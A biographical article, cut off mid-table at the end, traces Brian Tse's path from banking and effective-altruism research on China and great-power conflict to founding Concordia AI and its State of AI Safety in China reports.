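# Brian Tse: from research on global catastrophic risk to founding Concordia AI

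## Education, first jobs and the turn to global catastrophic risk

Brian Tse (谢旻希) is the founder and chief executive of Concordia AI (安远AI), which works on AI safety and governance from offices in Beijing and Singapore. Concordia is a social enterprise, meaning it serves a public purpose but may earn income like a company. Tse worked in banking and at a hardware start-up before joining a small international community that studies threats to civilisation. His career is interesting mainly because so few people have had one like it. He has advised Western AI groups and worked with Chinese institutions, and several times he had to decide which side to work from and what to build there.

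A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide harm, such as from nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over advanced AI. Tse's early talks and writing on these risks appeared in the venues of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Many outsiders know the movement for its advice on giving to charities in poor countries, but by 2018 some of its leading organisations regarded global catastrophic risks as more urgent.

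China mattered to nearly all of them because it had nuclear weapons, almost a fifth of the world's people and a new state plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Yet the movement's careers advice group, 80,000 Hours, reported in *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks* that organisations struggled to find anyone who knew both China and effective altruism well. Part of the reason was ignorance of China in the West. American colleges had three times as many students of French as of Chinese, and Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, had studied history at school for 13 years without a single module on China. People who did know China usually came from foreign policy, which tends to focus on the national interest, while effective altruists wanted people who would count everyone's interests equally. The gap closed slowly, and in a later guide, *China-related AI safety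 and governance*, 80,000 Hours guessed that as of 2021 only around 100 people worked full-time on coordination between China and the West over AI safety and governance.

### Studies and first jobs

Tse studied at the University of Hong Kong, Tsinghua University in Beijing and Harvard, according to an older biography from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research centre that began at Oxford. GovAI's current profile, *Brian Tse*, doesn't mention his education. Tsinghua is better supported than the other two because Tse himself mentioned it in October 2025 in *Chinese AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The older biography is the only source for Harvard. None of these accounts gives a degree, a subject or a date, or the order in which he attended the three universities. "Studied at Harvard" could mean a full degree or a term as a visitor, and it would take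 something like a dated CV or a university's list of graduates to settle which.

His first jobs are also thinly documented. According to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a biography published by a Singapore government conference on AI, he worked as an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he left out the bank and began with Tsinghua and a company making hardware for deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, "about 10 years ago", or around 2015. He named neither the company nor his job there. He said he was excited by AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, but more excited by the questions it raised about governing AI, which led him to Britain.

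This account may be too neat, since Tse gave it nearly a decade later, as the head of an AI safety organisation. The surviving material from 2018 shows that he had wider interests, in China's place in global problems generally and in war between the great powers.

### The 2018 guide to working with China

80,000 Hours published its guide to China in February 2018. In it, the group advised readers already familiar with effective altruism to become China specialists and added that career to its list of priority paths.

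Tse almost certainly co-wrote the 80,000 Hours guide. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography lists the original version, *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems*, under Todd and Tse, but lists the retitled version under Todd (2018) alone. Giving Compass, a service for donors that summarised the guide in its early wording, also credits both men, and 80,000 Hours' podcast notes call it Todd and Tse's article. It is harder to tell who wrote which part, though the personal anecdotes in the current text are Todd's.

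The same text contains what is probably a short biography of Tse. 80,000 Hours commissioned an unnamed expert to spend several weeks researching careers in China, and he drew on his own education at Tsinghua and the University of Hong Kong. He had worked for J.P. Morgan in Hong Kong and for an AI start-up in Beijing. He had also done projects related to China for four organisations:

- Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, on the welfare of farm animals
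- the Good Food Institute, which promotes substitutes for meat
- the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where GovAI began
- the Foundational Research Institute, which studied how to prevent suffering on a very large scale

The expert's description matches Brian Tse's history wherever the two can be compared, but the identification remains an inference because 80,000 Hours does not name the man. The farm-animal project makes it easy to confuse him with another researcher, Yip Fai Tse, who also advised Open Philanthropy on farmed animals, according to the Foresight Institute. But the bank and the Beijing start-up point to Brian Tse. If he is the expert, the guide drew partly on his own career when it recommended careers like his, which is a reason for some caution about that advice. 80,000 Hours did call the expert's work "very preliminary".

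The guide also covered how to bring these ideas to China, and 80,000 Hours firmly preferred building a few strong relationships with Chinese experts and publishing little. It thought harm was likely if people tried to grow a movement by spreading the ideas widely through translated books, websites and press coverage.

80,000 Hours' main reason was what it called lock-in. First impressions last and articles stay online for years, so a bad first message spoils later ones. The group had experienced this itself, as many people still thought its main advice was "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate, long after it had begun saying otherwise. A mistake could do more harm in China, because the government is wary of non-governmental groups that try to bring about change from below, and 80,000 Hours judged that a blacklisted organisation would almost never get off the list.

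The early translations also had problems. The Chinese phrase first used for "effective altruism", 有效利他主义, implied a great deal of self-sacrifice and sounded foreign. It also sounded like a political ideology, which was a disadvantage under a one-party government. One candidate for "existential risk", 生存危机, closely resembled 生化危机, the Chinese title of the *Resident Evil* video games. The standard English materials focused on donations to charities in Africa, but giving abroad was rare in China and the government had barred foreign nonprofits from raising funds there. 80,000 Hours suggested that a Chinese writer might do better to start with Mozi, who wrote about concern for all people around 400 BCE, than with the Australian philosopher Peter Singer.

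According to the guide, work on China lacked understanding rather than funds. This gave a Hong Kong banker with Tse's interests a reason to leave the bank rather than stay and give money away, the route 80,000 Hours had once made famous. No account records whether Tse considered his own move in those terms.

80,000 Hours wanted at least 10 people in the movement to have good knowledge of the field within a few years, by which it meant three years or more of studying the relevant topics or living in China. It suggested that four work on AI, two on biological risks, two on foreign relations and one on something else, which adds up to nine rather than 10. It estimated that 30 or more people would have to try the path seriously to end up with 10, within a network of over 100.

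Todd argued against outreach at greater length in a March 2018 forum post, *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages*. He mentioned that he had overseen the funding and mentoring of someone who worked full-time on helping Western organisations learn about China. This may well have been Tse too, though the post gives less evidence of it than the guide does. Todd proposed starting again from scratch, by asking what William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Doing Good Better* introduced many people to the movement, would have written if he had been Chinese. He thought organisers should find around 100 committed people through personal contact and test written material on them before publishing any of it.

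Some replies to Todd's post improved on his argument. David Moss pointed out that most of Todd's reasons were reasons to avoid mass publicity, and that small groups might still need a few good texts in their own language. A commenter from the movement's German organisation supported Todd, saying that books by MacAskill and Singer had come out in German early and that the organisation then found it hard to shake off the idea that effective altruism was only about donating. The most useful reply for the Chinese case came from a Chinese national living in the West, who broadly agreed with Todd but doubted that personal contact was safe. About ten years earlier, missionary friends had told this commenter that the police watched their meetings closely and kept them to fewer than 20 people. So the quiet approach lowers the risk of a bad public message but does much less to reduce the risk of official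 suspicion, because a handful of foreigners cultivating well-placed experts could look worse to the authorities than a website.

Waiting also had disadvantages. In *Question about contacting EAs in China*, a 2023 forum thread, a commenter remarked with heavy irony that Todd's caution had held up most translation into Chinese for many years, but gave no examples. In January 2022, Todd looked back on his post and thought it had had some influence. He stood by the argument for countries such as China, but wished he had stressed that expansion was very important once a capable team of native speakers existed. He was also more in favour of expansion than he had been in 2018.

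### The 2018 talk on great-power conflict

Later in 2018 Tse spoke under his own name at EA Global London, one of the movement's conferences. The transcript was published the following March as Tse (2019), *Risks from great power conflicts*. He asked whether preventing war between the great powers should be one of the movement's priorities, using its usual tests of how large, neglected and solvable a problem is. He used "great powers" to mean the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the US, the UK, France, Russia and China).

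Tse first had to address the objection that wars between great powers may be dying out. The historian John Lewis Gaddis had named the period since 1945 the "Long Peace", and the psychologist Steven Pinker credited it to trade, democracy and international society. Five hundred years ago the great powers were almost always fighting one another, and the share of time they spend at war has fallen steadily since. For most of that time the wars became rarer but deadlier. After 1945 they were fewer, shorter and less deadly, and Pinker expected that to continue.

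Tse contrasted Pinker's view with that of the statistician Nassim Taleb, who held that a war with 10 million casualties comes about once a century, so 70 years without one cannot establish a trend. If such wars occur at random at an average of one per century, the chance of a 70-year gap is e^(−0.7), or about 50%. The length of the Long Peace is therefore weak evidence for Pinker's view, though he may still be right. Tse added that nuclear weapons may have changed the process that produces wars, in which case older data are a poor guide for either argument.

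He then turned to a 2015 poll of 50 experts on international relations. Sixty per cent of them thought the risk had grown over the previous decade. Their median estimate was a 5% chance that a nuclear conflict between great powers would kill at least 80 million people in the next 20 years.

If the risk is the same every year, a 5% chance over 20 years means a yearly chance p where (1 − p)^20 = 0.95, so p is about 0.26%, or one in 390. At that rate, the chance over a century is about 23%. Multiplying 5% by 80 million gives a minimum of 4 million expected deaths over the 20 years, or 200,000 a year. Nobody has a track record in forecasting events of this kind, so the 5% figure is only an informed guess, but it would have to be too high by a very large factor for the problem to be small.

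Tse also cited theories that rivalry between great powers never ends, or that a rising power and a ruling one tend towards war, as Athens and Sparta did. These theories add less than the poll because they give reasons to expect tension but no way to derive a probability from it.

The central idea of the talk was that great-power conflict is a risk factor for catastrophe, as tobacco is for disease. Tobacco raises the rates of many diseases, so a health service that counted only one of them would underestimate the harm. Conflict between great powers could likewise lead to disaster by several routes. A nuclear war might darken the sky and cause mass starvation. Less directly, rivalry pushes countries to take risks in order to get a technology first. Tse gave the example of India, which began its nuclear weapons programme after its 1962 war with China. He thought a similar race in advanced AI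 would probably be catastrophic, even without a war, because the competitors might give up safety work for speed.

Just as a low tobacco tax increases smoking, some new technologies could increase conflict. Tse's examples were space mining, nanotechnology weapons, gene editing, and geoengineering (deliberately altering the planet's climate). If either China or India tried to cool its own climate, the other would feel the effects.

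Tse was careful not to overstate how neglected the area was. Governments want peace, universities study war, and the US alone budgeted tens of billions of dollars for nuclear security. But he found that little work on nuclear policy was done outside the US, and that experts on international relations paid little attention to the newer technologies.

He was least sure about the test of solvability, and called his remarks on it "pretty speculative". He found a weakness in each possible remedy. Dialogue may achieve little unless interests already align. His own example supports this, since the powers he named as settling their disputes by discussion during the Cold War (the US, the UK, France, Germany and Japan) were on the same side. Trade restrains a state that expects to keep profiting from it, but a state that fears decline may prefer to fight now. The campaigns against nuclear weapons were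 too recent to judge. He therefore recommended only more research, starting with finding out which questions matter. That seems right for the evidence he had. The talk made a much better case for the size of the problem than for any remedy, and even an enormous problem can be a poor use of one person's career if nobody knows what would help.

When the transcript of Tse's talk appeared, a commenter accepted the core argument but disputed the examples. The commenter thought AI and biological weapons looked far more dangerous than space mining or gene editing, which they expected to matter only in several decades, and that trying to stop China from editing genes seemed almost hopeless. Tse had discussed AI prominently in the body of the talk, so the objection does not affect his main idea. It does weaken his closing summary, which listed nanotechnology, gene editing and space mining as the neglected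 niches and left out AI. He had also said that space mining and geoengineering were possible within 10 to 15 years. Eight years later, the US and China are in dispute over AI chips rather than space mining.

After the talk, the host asked what part the United Nations might play. Tse was "a little bit skeptical". He thought that companies and nonprofits would respond to fast-moving technologies sooner than the UN could through its bureaucracy. The UN is also an organisation of states, which had driven the development of nuclear and biological weapons, whereas private firms would have a large part in AI. He preferred agreements between firms or between laboratories, and meetings at which researchers from different countries settle on shared principles. His model was Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists agreed on limits to genetic engineering in 1975 and where AI researchers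 had met more recently.

On 5 January 2019, Tse gave a talk at a conference on beneficial AI titled *Towards a global community of shared future in AGI*. It was about global coordination over artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can).

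## Advising Western AI groups and Chinese institutions

From about 2018 to 2020, Tse passed ideas and contacts between Western AI groups and Chinese institutions that seldom met. He worked as an outside affiliate, adviser, consultant and translator, which let him deal with all of these organisations. A staff job at one laboratory or research centre would have given him more say there and left a clearer record. It is now hard to tell how much he did for any one organisation.

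### GovAI, DeepMind and the Partnership on AI

By his own account, Tse began as a policy affiliate of GovAI, an outside associate not on its staff. He said on The Cognitive Revolution that he had studied the past governance of dual-use (civilian and military) technologies. GovAI lists no publications on his profile, so the content of that research is unclear. He also presented work on international cooperation at DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London, and advised "several AI authors" on publishing in China. GovAI doesn't name these authors or date the presentation.

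Tse was also a senior adviser to the Partnership on AI, a consortium of companies and civil society groups that discusses good practice in AI. SCAI and the Bush China Foundation, an American group concerned with relations with China, both mention the post in their biographies of him, but their agreement is weak evidence because speakers usually supply such biographies themselves.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report on how AI developers can back up their promises, provides better evidence. It lists Tse as a co-author affiliated with both the Future of Humanity Institute and the Partnership. Three other co-authors gave the Partnership as their affiliation and would probably have noticed a false claim. It is unclear when he held the post or what he advised on.

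He may have contributed little to the report. It lists 59 authors roughly in order of contribution, and he is 47th. An author could contribute by reviewing a single section, and only the five lead authors had to endorse the whole report. But Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in AI, is 58th, so a low place on the list is weak evidence of a person's standing.

### GPT-2 and the OpenAI Charter

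Tse also said on the podcast that he had consulted for OpenAI "around 2019" on the social effects of early language models and how to release them. His example was GPT-2, which could continue a text for several plausible paragraphs.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a much smaller version, explaining in *Better Language Models* that people might use such systems to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce abuse and spam. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the largest that November. The intervals gave it time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

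The decision divided AI researchers. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an article in the online AI magazine The Gradient, supported holding the model back, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), on the website of the teaching group fast.ai, made a case for full release. Its author did not claim to know the right answer, but thought the case for release had received too little careful attention.

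Whoever was right, one company could delay access to a model only until someone else published a similar one. By November, as OpenAI acknowledged, others had already released larger language models. OpenAI finished its staged release anyway, as a test case for future developers. To keep a dangerous model out of circulation for long, laboratories in several countries would need to share rules about what to publish, and few people in OpenAI's circle had contacts at Chinese laboratories.

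Tse did not say what he advised or whether OpenAI followed his advice. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), has since called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" in retrospect. He added in *Our principles* that it had led OpenAI to its later practice of releasing systems step by step and learning from their use.

Tse's work on the OpenAI Charter, the company's 2018 statement of principles, is much better documented. GovAI credits him with writing the Chinese version, and OpenAI named him as the translator on the Charter page, as archived in January 2023.

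The translation is mostly close, but it makes OpenAI sound slightly friendlier and less legalistic. In English, OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), while in Chinese it is willing to help other research institutions build it jointly (愿意帮助其它研究机构共同建造). OpenAI's "fiduciary duty" to humanity, a legal term for the obligations of a trustee, becomes a "first task" of being responsible to human civilisation. The Chinese also specifies human values (与人类价值观相符), where the English phrase "value-aligned" leaves open whose values count.

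### Ethics principles, a book and workshops

After returning to Beijing, Tse worked with the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute. He told The Cognitive Revolution that this work included developing "one of the first AI ethics principles from Chinese institutions", but didn't name the document. The most likely candidate is the Beijing AI Principles, which the academy published in May 2019.

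No source confirms that the principles Tse worked on were the Beijing AI Principles, and there are two reasons to doubt it. He placed this work after his consulting for OpenAI "around 2019", which would be late for a document published in May 2019, though he may not have kept to strict order in a short spoken summary. He also praised the Beijing AI Principles in a talk that year without mentioning any part in them.

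He also co-edited the book *Global Perspective on AI Governance* (全球视野下的人工智能治理) for Tongji University Press in Shanghai. Neither the Bush China Foundation nor SCAI gives its year or names the other editors. According to SCAI, he served on the programme committees of AI safety workshops at AAAI and IJCAI, two large general AI conferences, and at ICFEM, which covers mathematical methods for checking software. Such committees choose which papers to accept, so this work was more technical than his other roles.

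### The 2019 talk on cooperation with China

Tse explained the thinking behind this work at an EA Global conference in 2019, a year after his talk there on great-power conflict. He complained that people always brought up China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030 but hardly ever its calls for cooperation on safety and ethics. He preferred the political scientist Joseph Nye's term "cooperative rivalry", which allows for both. He then looked for precedents and practical steps for addressing accidents, misuse and racing.

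His example of an accident was the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US shares suddenly lost about $1 trillion, partly because of automated trading. The crash immediately affected markets abroad. He found two precedents for cooperating on such problems. The Chinese technology company Baidu had joined the Partnership on AI, citing safety as a major reason. The American and Chinese governments had both funded a nuclear security centre in Beijing, which exchanged technical information to reduce the risk of accidents.

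Tse proposed that researchers from both sides attend the same safety workshops and that laboratories use common safety tests. He also wanted international technical standards and more discussion of good practice through the Partnership. Preventing accidents is the easiest of his subjects to cooperate on, because no country wants its own systems to fail. But more reliable systems are also more useful to armies, which limits what rivals will share.

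He discussed misuse by starting with GPT-2 and then turning to computer security. By his account, a computer worm attack on a major American company in 1989 led to the creation of FIRST, an international body through which security teams share information about incidents. He counted ten American and eight Chinese members. He was also encouraged that a Tsinghua team had won both the attack and defence tracks of a Google Brain competition on images altered to fool AI systems.

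Tse's main proposal on misuse was that laboratories agree on publication norms. The Partnership had held a seminar on research openness after the GPT-2 controversy. Participants agreed that if the field adopted any restrictions, the standards should be the same for everyone, but they did not call for restrictions.

FIRST is an imperfect precedent for a publication norm. Its members share information about attacks, which makes them all safer. Under a publication norm, a laboratory has to hold back its own work before anyone has been harmed, while a competitor that ignores the norm gets the credit. FIRST is a better precedent for sharing reports of AI incidents, which Brundage and colleagues recommended the following year.

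Tse used a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018 as an example of companies racing each other. He said the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared its extreme sensitivity would make them look bad next to their competitors. He gave no source for that motive, and his argument depends on it. If the engineers only wanted a smoother ride, the crash shows poor judgement about safety, but not a race.

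For races between countries, he looked to "no first use" pledges, in which a state promises not to be the first to use a weapon. China made one for nuclear weapons in 1964, and states have used similar norms for blinding lasers and offensive weapons in space. Tse saw that such pledges are difficult to extend to AI because it is hard to specify and verify that nobody has used a given technology. Outsiders may never learn that AI helped to plan a cyberattack, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. He left this as an open question. Brundage and colleagues later worked on part of it, proposing outside audits and precise measurement of the computing power a project uses.

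Tse thought both sides first had to recognise the danger and know that the other recognised it too. He cited Fu Ying, an influential Chinese diplomat, who had said that Chinese technologists and policymakers agreed AI was a threat to humankind. He considered the Beijing AI Principles China's most significant contribution to avoiding a malicious race. He suggested calling the danger "the Bostrom Trap", after the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had influenced Chinese thinkers.

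His most ambitious proposal was that leading laboratories consider adopting a promise from the OpenAI Charter. OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. It gave a typical trigger as "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" and said it would work out the details case by case. The promise removes the reason to rush at the end, when haste would be most dangerous. But each laboratory would decide for itself whether a rival's values were acceptable, so one that wanted to keep racing could always say they were not.

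Tse was involved in some of the examples he cited. He translated the Charter and advised the Partnership around this time, and he may have worked on the Beijing AI Principles. The published introduction to his talk mentions only his affiliation with the Future of Humanity Institute. His examples can still be good, but listeners would have judged them more accurately if they had known about his involvement.

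The Charter's promise is still on OpenAI's website. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG re Notice of Conditions of Non-Objection* (2025) requires the company to publish the Charter. But Altman did not include the promise in his 2026 principles. He wrote only that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" before going further.

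There has been more cooperation between American companies. In September 2026, OpenAI revealed that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, as Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called on the industry to slow down and asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" such work. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards but defended competition as a source of progress. Tse had wanted such cooperation to include Chinese laboratories. The Associated Press reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) that the US and China were still racing in September, even as both voiced concern about the risks.

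### Objections to the talk

Near the end of the talk, Tse said that he had set aside industrial espionage, civil-military fusion and civil liberties because each needed its own discussion. That was reasonable for a short talk, but all three affect his boldest proposal. To know when to stop competing, laboratories must reveal how close they are to AGI, which is information an industrial spy would want. Under civil-military fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between civilian firms and the armed forces, an American laboratory assisting a Chinese one might also be assisting China's army. Disagreements over surveillance and free speech would make it hard to agree on which projects are "value-aligned".

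The host, Nathan Labenz, asked whether relations between the two countries were as bad as the news suggested. Tse called the situation worrying but said his talk was about the next five to 20 years, and that researchers and companies, not only governments, could cooperate. He added that, in game theory, parties are more likely to cooperate when they share very large gains and dangers.

Large stakes alone are not enough to make a laboratory do safety work, though. Suppose a laboratory gains w by skipping safety work and getting ahead, but adds danger to itself equivalent to a loss of d. It has a reason to skip the work whenever w is greater than d, and more powerful AI raises both. Much of the danger also falls on other people, and a selfish laboratory does not count that part in d. Greater awareness of the risk helps where laboratories underestimate d, but beyond that somebody has to change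 the incentives.

An audience member assumed that the Communist Party had the final say on everything in China and asked how to work within that constraint. Labenz asked more sharply whether any progress was possible without the party's support, and how to get that support. Tse objected to what he took to be the question's assumption that government involvement is bad. He said that if Tsinghua held an AI safety conference with official support, that would be fine and would still allow researchers to work together.

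He was right that official involvement does not have to ruin such a meeting, and any serious agreement on AI would need governments. But he never said whether the party has the final say. If it does, Chinese laboratories can keep their promises only as long as the party lets them, and cooperation between researchers is a weaker safeguard than he suggested.

He gave a better answer when Labenz brought up the first gene-edited babies, born in China the year before. Hundreds of Chinese scientists had condemned the experiment in an open letter, much as their American and British colleagues had, and the government then wanted to improve its regulations. This is good evidence that Chinese scientists share international norms and that officials sometimes act on them. It was an easy case, however, because the government had little to lose by disowning one scientist at a small laboratory and would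 find it much harder to give up a leading AI company.

Tse worried most that the growing split between the countries might keep Chinese scientists from getting American visas and make Americans afraid to associate with them. Labenz asked what people could do if others suspected them for seeming too friendly to one side. Tse said it was hard to give a general answer, although his own work exposed him to that risk.

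### The gap in AI capability

Tse said China was "nowhere near the U.S." in overall AI capability. He said Chinese companies cared more about products and short-term profit, and that American laboratories typically had two research scientists for every engineer, while Chinese companies had the reverse. He added that the head of Tencent's AI laboratory, who was interested in AGI-related ideas, had left for a university after two years.

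That was in 2019, and the gap is now a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the best public models with the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, while the overall leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An American model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, found that open-weight models from all countries had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Neither comparison covers models that laboratories keep private, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

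The change makes Tse's proposal about the Charter more relevant than when he made it. In 2019, no Chinese laboratory was likely to get close to AGI before OpenAI. If one did now, OpenAI would have to decide whether its promise applied.

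## Founding Concordia AI in Beijing

Much of what Tse proposed in 2019 required someone to keep Western and Chinese researchers in regular contact. One outside adviser could do only a limited amount of this alone, so he founded Concordia AI. On The Cognitive Revolution, he said he did so "around that time", referring to his work with the Beijing Academy of AI, and that the goal was "bridging these different worlds".

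Tse did not give a year, but he said the academy work came after his consulting for OpenAI, which fits the founding date usually given, about 2020. Concordia AI's description of itself in its 2024 report doesn't give a founding year either, and no registration record has been found that would settle the date.

The Chinese name, 安远, joins the characters for "safe" and "far". In English the organisation was first called Concordia Consulting, and it published its first big report under that name in October 2023. GovAI still uses the old name. The organisation had become Concordia AI by the time its newsletter covered November's AI Safety Summit in Britain, in *AI Safety in China #4*. An SCAI biography dated 4 December also used the new name. Nobody seems to have explained the change publicly. The new name describes the organisation's subject rather than how it earned money, which was probably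 more useful once foreign governments and laboratories had begun to read its work.

### Location, legal form and money

Tse had to decide where to work, what legal form Concordia AI should take, whom to address and whose money to accept. He has said little about his reasons, so most of them must be inferred.

The main argument for Beijing was that an organisation there could get to know technology and policy circles at once. Tse said on the podcast that the two are closely intertwined in Chinese cities, while Silicon Valley and Washington have quite different cultures. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), Tse and two colleagues wrote that hosting forums and advising on policy inside China put them in "a unique position" to understand what was happening there.

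The main argument for going abroad was freedom. AI Governance Exchange, which also tries to connect China and the West on AI safety, chose Singapore because the Chinese government tightly controls nonprofits, as it explained in its Manifund appeal for donations, *AI Safety Bridge in China Seed Funding*. The group acknowledged that its work overlapped with Concordia's but cited its Singapore base as the difference.

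Beijing was the better choice for what Tse wanted to do because Chinese standards committees and industry bodies are much more likely to give a seat to a local organisation than to a foreign one. In return, he accepted that Concordia could not openly campaign against Chinese policies it thought dangerous.

He also chose a social enterprise over a charity. More recent reports suggest that Chinese donors would have been a poor source of support. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) quoted the writer Nick Corvino, who thought independent safety researchers in China had "basically no money". Chinese social organisations and Red Cross bodies received donations worth an estimated 151 billion yuan in 2023, including 14.6 billion for scientific research, but nobody has worked out how much went to AI safety. Companies gave more than three quarters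 of the total, so a charity might have depended on them almost as much as a consultancy does.

Charities also face political conditions. Since a 2023 amendment, China's Charity Law has stated that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. The amendment came too late to affect Tse's decision, but a founder could have foreseen such pressure.

A social enterprise does not have to wait for donors. But companies pay for what helps them, and no customer has an obvious reason to pay for a free public report on the whole field. Either consulting income has to subsidise such work or someone else has to fund it.

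Concordia's exact legal form is unclear. Zhou, Ng and Tse called it a "certified social enterprise" and the only one in China focused on AI safety and governance, but they did not name the certifier. The certification concerns Concordia's purpose, not whether it is registered as a company. The Bush China Foundation calls it a start-up, and its consulting fees and original name also suggest that it is a company.

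Tse followed the 2018 advice against mass outreach. In its early years Concordia organised what it described as China's first lecture series on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The speakers included the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah. Concordia translated several works on alignment into Chinese to publicise the lectures. This was less risky than translating effective altruism texts, since a Chinese engineer could read the material as computer science and ignore the movement it came from. A public campaign might have put more pressure on companies, but Concordia could also have lost its access to officials.

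Foreign money was probably easier to find than Chinese money, because Western funders already cared about the subject. But China's Overseas NGO Law restricts how foreign nonprofits can spend money there. They must either register a representative office or file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner and route the funds through that partner's bank account. Taking money from either the US or China could also make Concordia suspect in the other country's capital.

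Zhou, Ng and Tse said no government or political group funded Concordia. They disclosed consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore as a possible conflict of interest, but said none of this business was related to the report. They did not name the companies, give amounts, or mention private donors or foundations. It is therefore unclear from their disclosure whether Concordia had foreign grants or how much of its costs the fees covered.

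Little is public about the staff either. The best-documented colleague is Kwan Yee Ng, who had been a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and then worked at Peking University with the international relations scholar Wang Jisi. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*, she managed Concordia's dealings with the United Nations, the global AI summits and unofficial dialogues between countries. She and Tse had both worked in Oxford's small AI governance community and in Beijing, a combination 80,000 Hours had found to be rare.

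### Three lines of work

Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that Concordia's work has three parts. It helps write AI safety standards and advises government bodies on policy. It helps AI companies develop safety frameworks and adopt good practices. It also promotes international dialogue by holding forums, attending summits and explaining developments in the region to foreigners.

Early in its policy work, Concordia was selected as deputy chief expert of a safety committee at the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. Four central government departments oversee the alliance, which works closely with a government think tank, so the position gave Concordia a way to reach both officials and companies. What Concordia achieved there is less clear. The committee's first safety benchmark mostly tested for forbidden content and data security. It also included questions on whether a model would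 demand rights or show hostility to humanity, but nobody has said whether Concordia suggested them.

The second part has changed since the 2024 report, where it was "field-building", or getting more Chinese researchers to work on AI safety. Concordia had organised a fellowship on safety and alignment, and in June 2023 it co-hosted a full-day forum on the subject at the Beijing Academy of AI's annual conference. It was already earning consulting fees from companies, but it named no client, so there is no clear example from before 2025 of a company changing its safety practice on Concordia's advice. The closest is a report it co-wrote on how to responsibly release powerful models that anyone can download. The first well-documented case came in 2025, when it wrote a risk framework with Shanghai AI Lab.

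The shift makes sense because a new field first needs people who understand the problem, and advice on how to test and release powerful models became more urgent once Chinese companies were building them.

Concordia's dialogue work included specific proposals at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. In *Concordia AI at the AI Seoul Summit*, it called for an international network that would keep testing AI systems for early signs of danger in every major centre of development. It suggested that national AI safety institutes could take part, along with other organisations that test in the public interest. Including these other organisations mattered because China, one of the two leading AI powers, had no national institute at the time and would have been left out of a network open only to official institutes. Concordia pointed out that a government-affiliated think tank and two government-funded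 laboratories there were already doing such tests.

Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* that Concordia was still doing this kind of work in October 2026, when a delegation briefed OpenAI staff in San Francisco on China's approach to AI safety.

### The State of AI Safety in China

Concordia became known abroad mainly through its English-language report series, *State of AI Safety in China*. Ng explained the need for the reports in Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast episode with Tse. After the launch of ChatGPT, she said, some influential people had described AI as a zero-sum contest and argued that China did not care about the risks or was unlikely to act on them. Few people outside China could check these claims, since most of the evidence was in Chinese.

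The first edition, published in October 2023, was about 160 pages long. It covered regulation, diplomacy, technical research, expert opinion, company practice and public opinion. Its authors knew of no earlier attempt to survey the whole field. They found that China's rules could be adapted to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), but that the government was not yet using them that way. Chinese laboratories had mostly been passive about the most serious risks.

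Britain held its AI Safety Summit within weeks, and Tse shared the report with other participants. Concordia later briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

The May 2024 edition covered the same areas in 107 slides and put more emphasis on counting. It collected papers on frontier AI safety to which Chinese researchers had contributed substantially, starting from April 2023. It left out work on smaller models, military AI and the protection of AI systems from theft or attack. The last exclusion requires care in Chinese, where 安全 means both "safety" and "security".

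They then looked at each paper's last two or three authors, who usually guide the research in this field. A group counted as "key" if one of its members was among those last authors on at least three papers. Eleven groups qualified, down from 13 in the first edition, but only because the standard was much higher. They dropped five groups that had published too little, merged two at Tsinghua that had the same leader, and added four. Over the same period, output rose from an average of six papers a month to nearly 15.

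Concordia updated the counts at the end of the year in *AI Safety in China: 2024 in Review* (2025) and has since published two more full editions. It announced the latest, along with an interactive website, in its newsletter on 14 July 2026.

| Edition or update | Papers a month | Key groups | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | about 7 (2023 average, counted later) | 13 | Zhou, Ng and Tse; Concordia AI |
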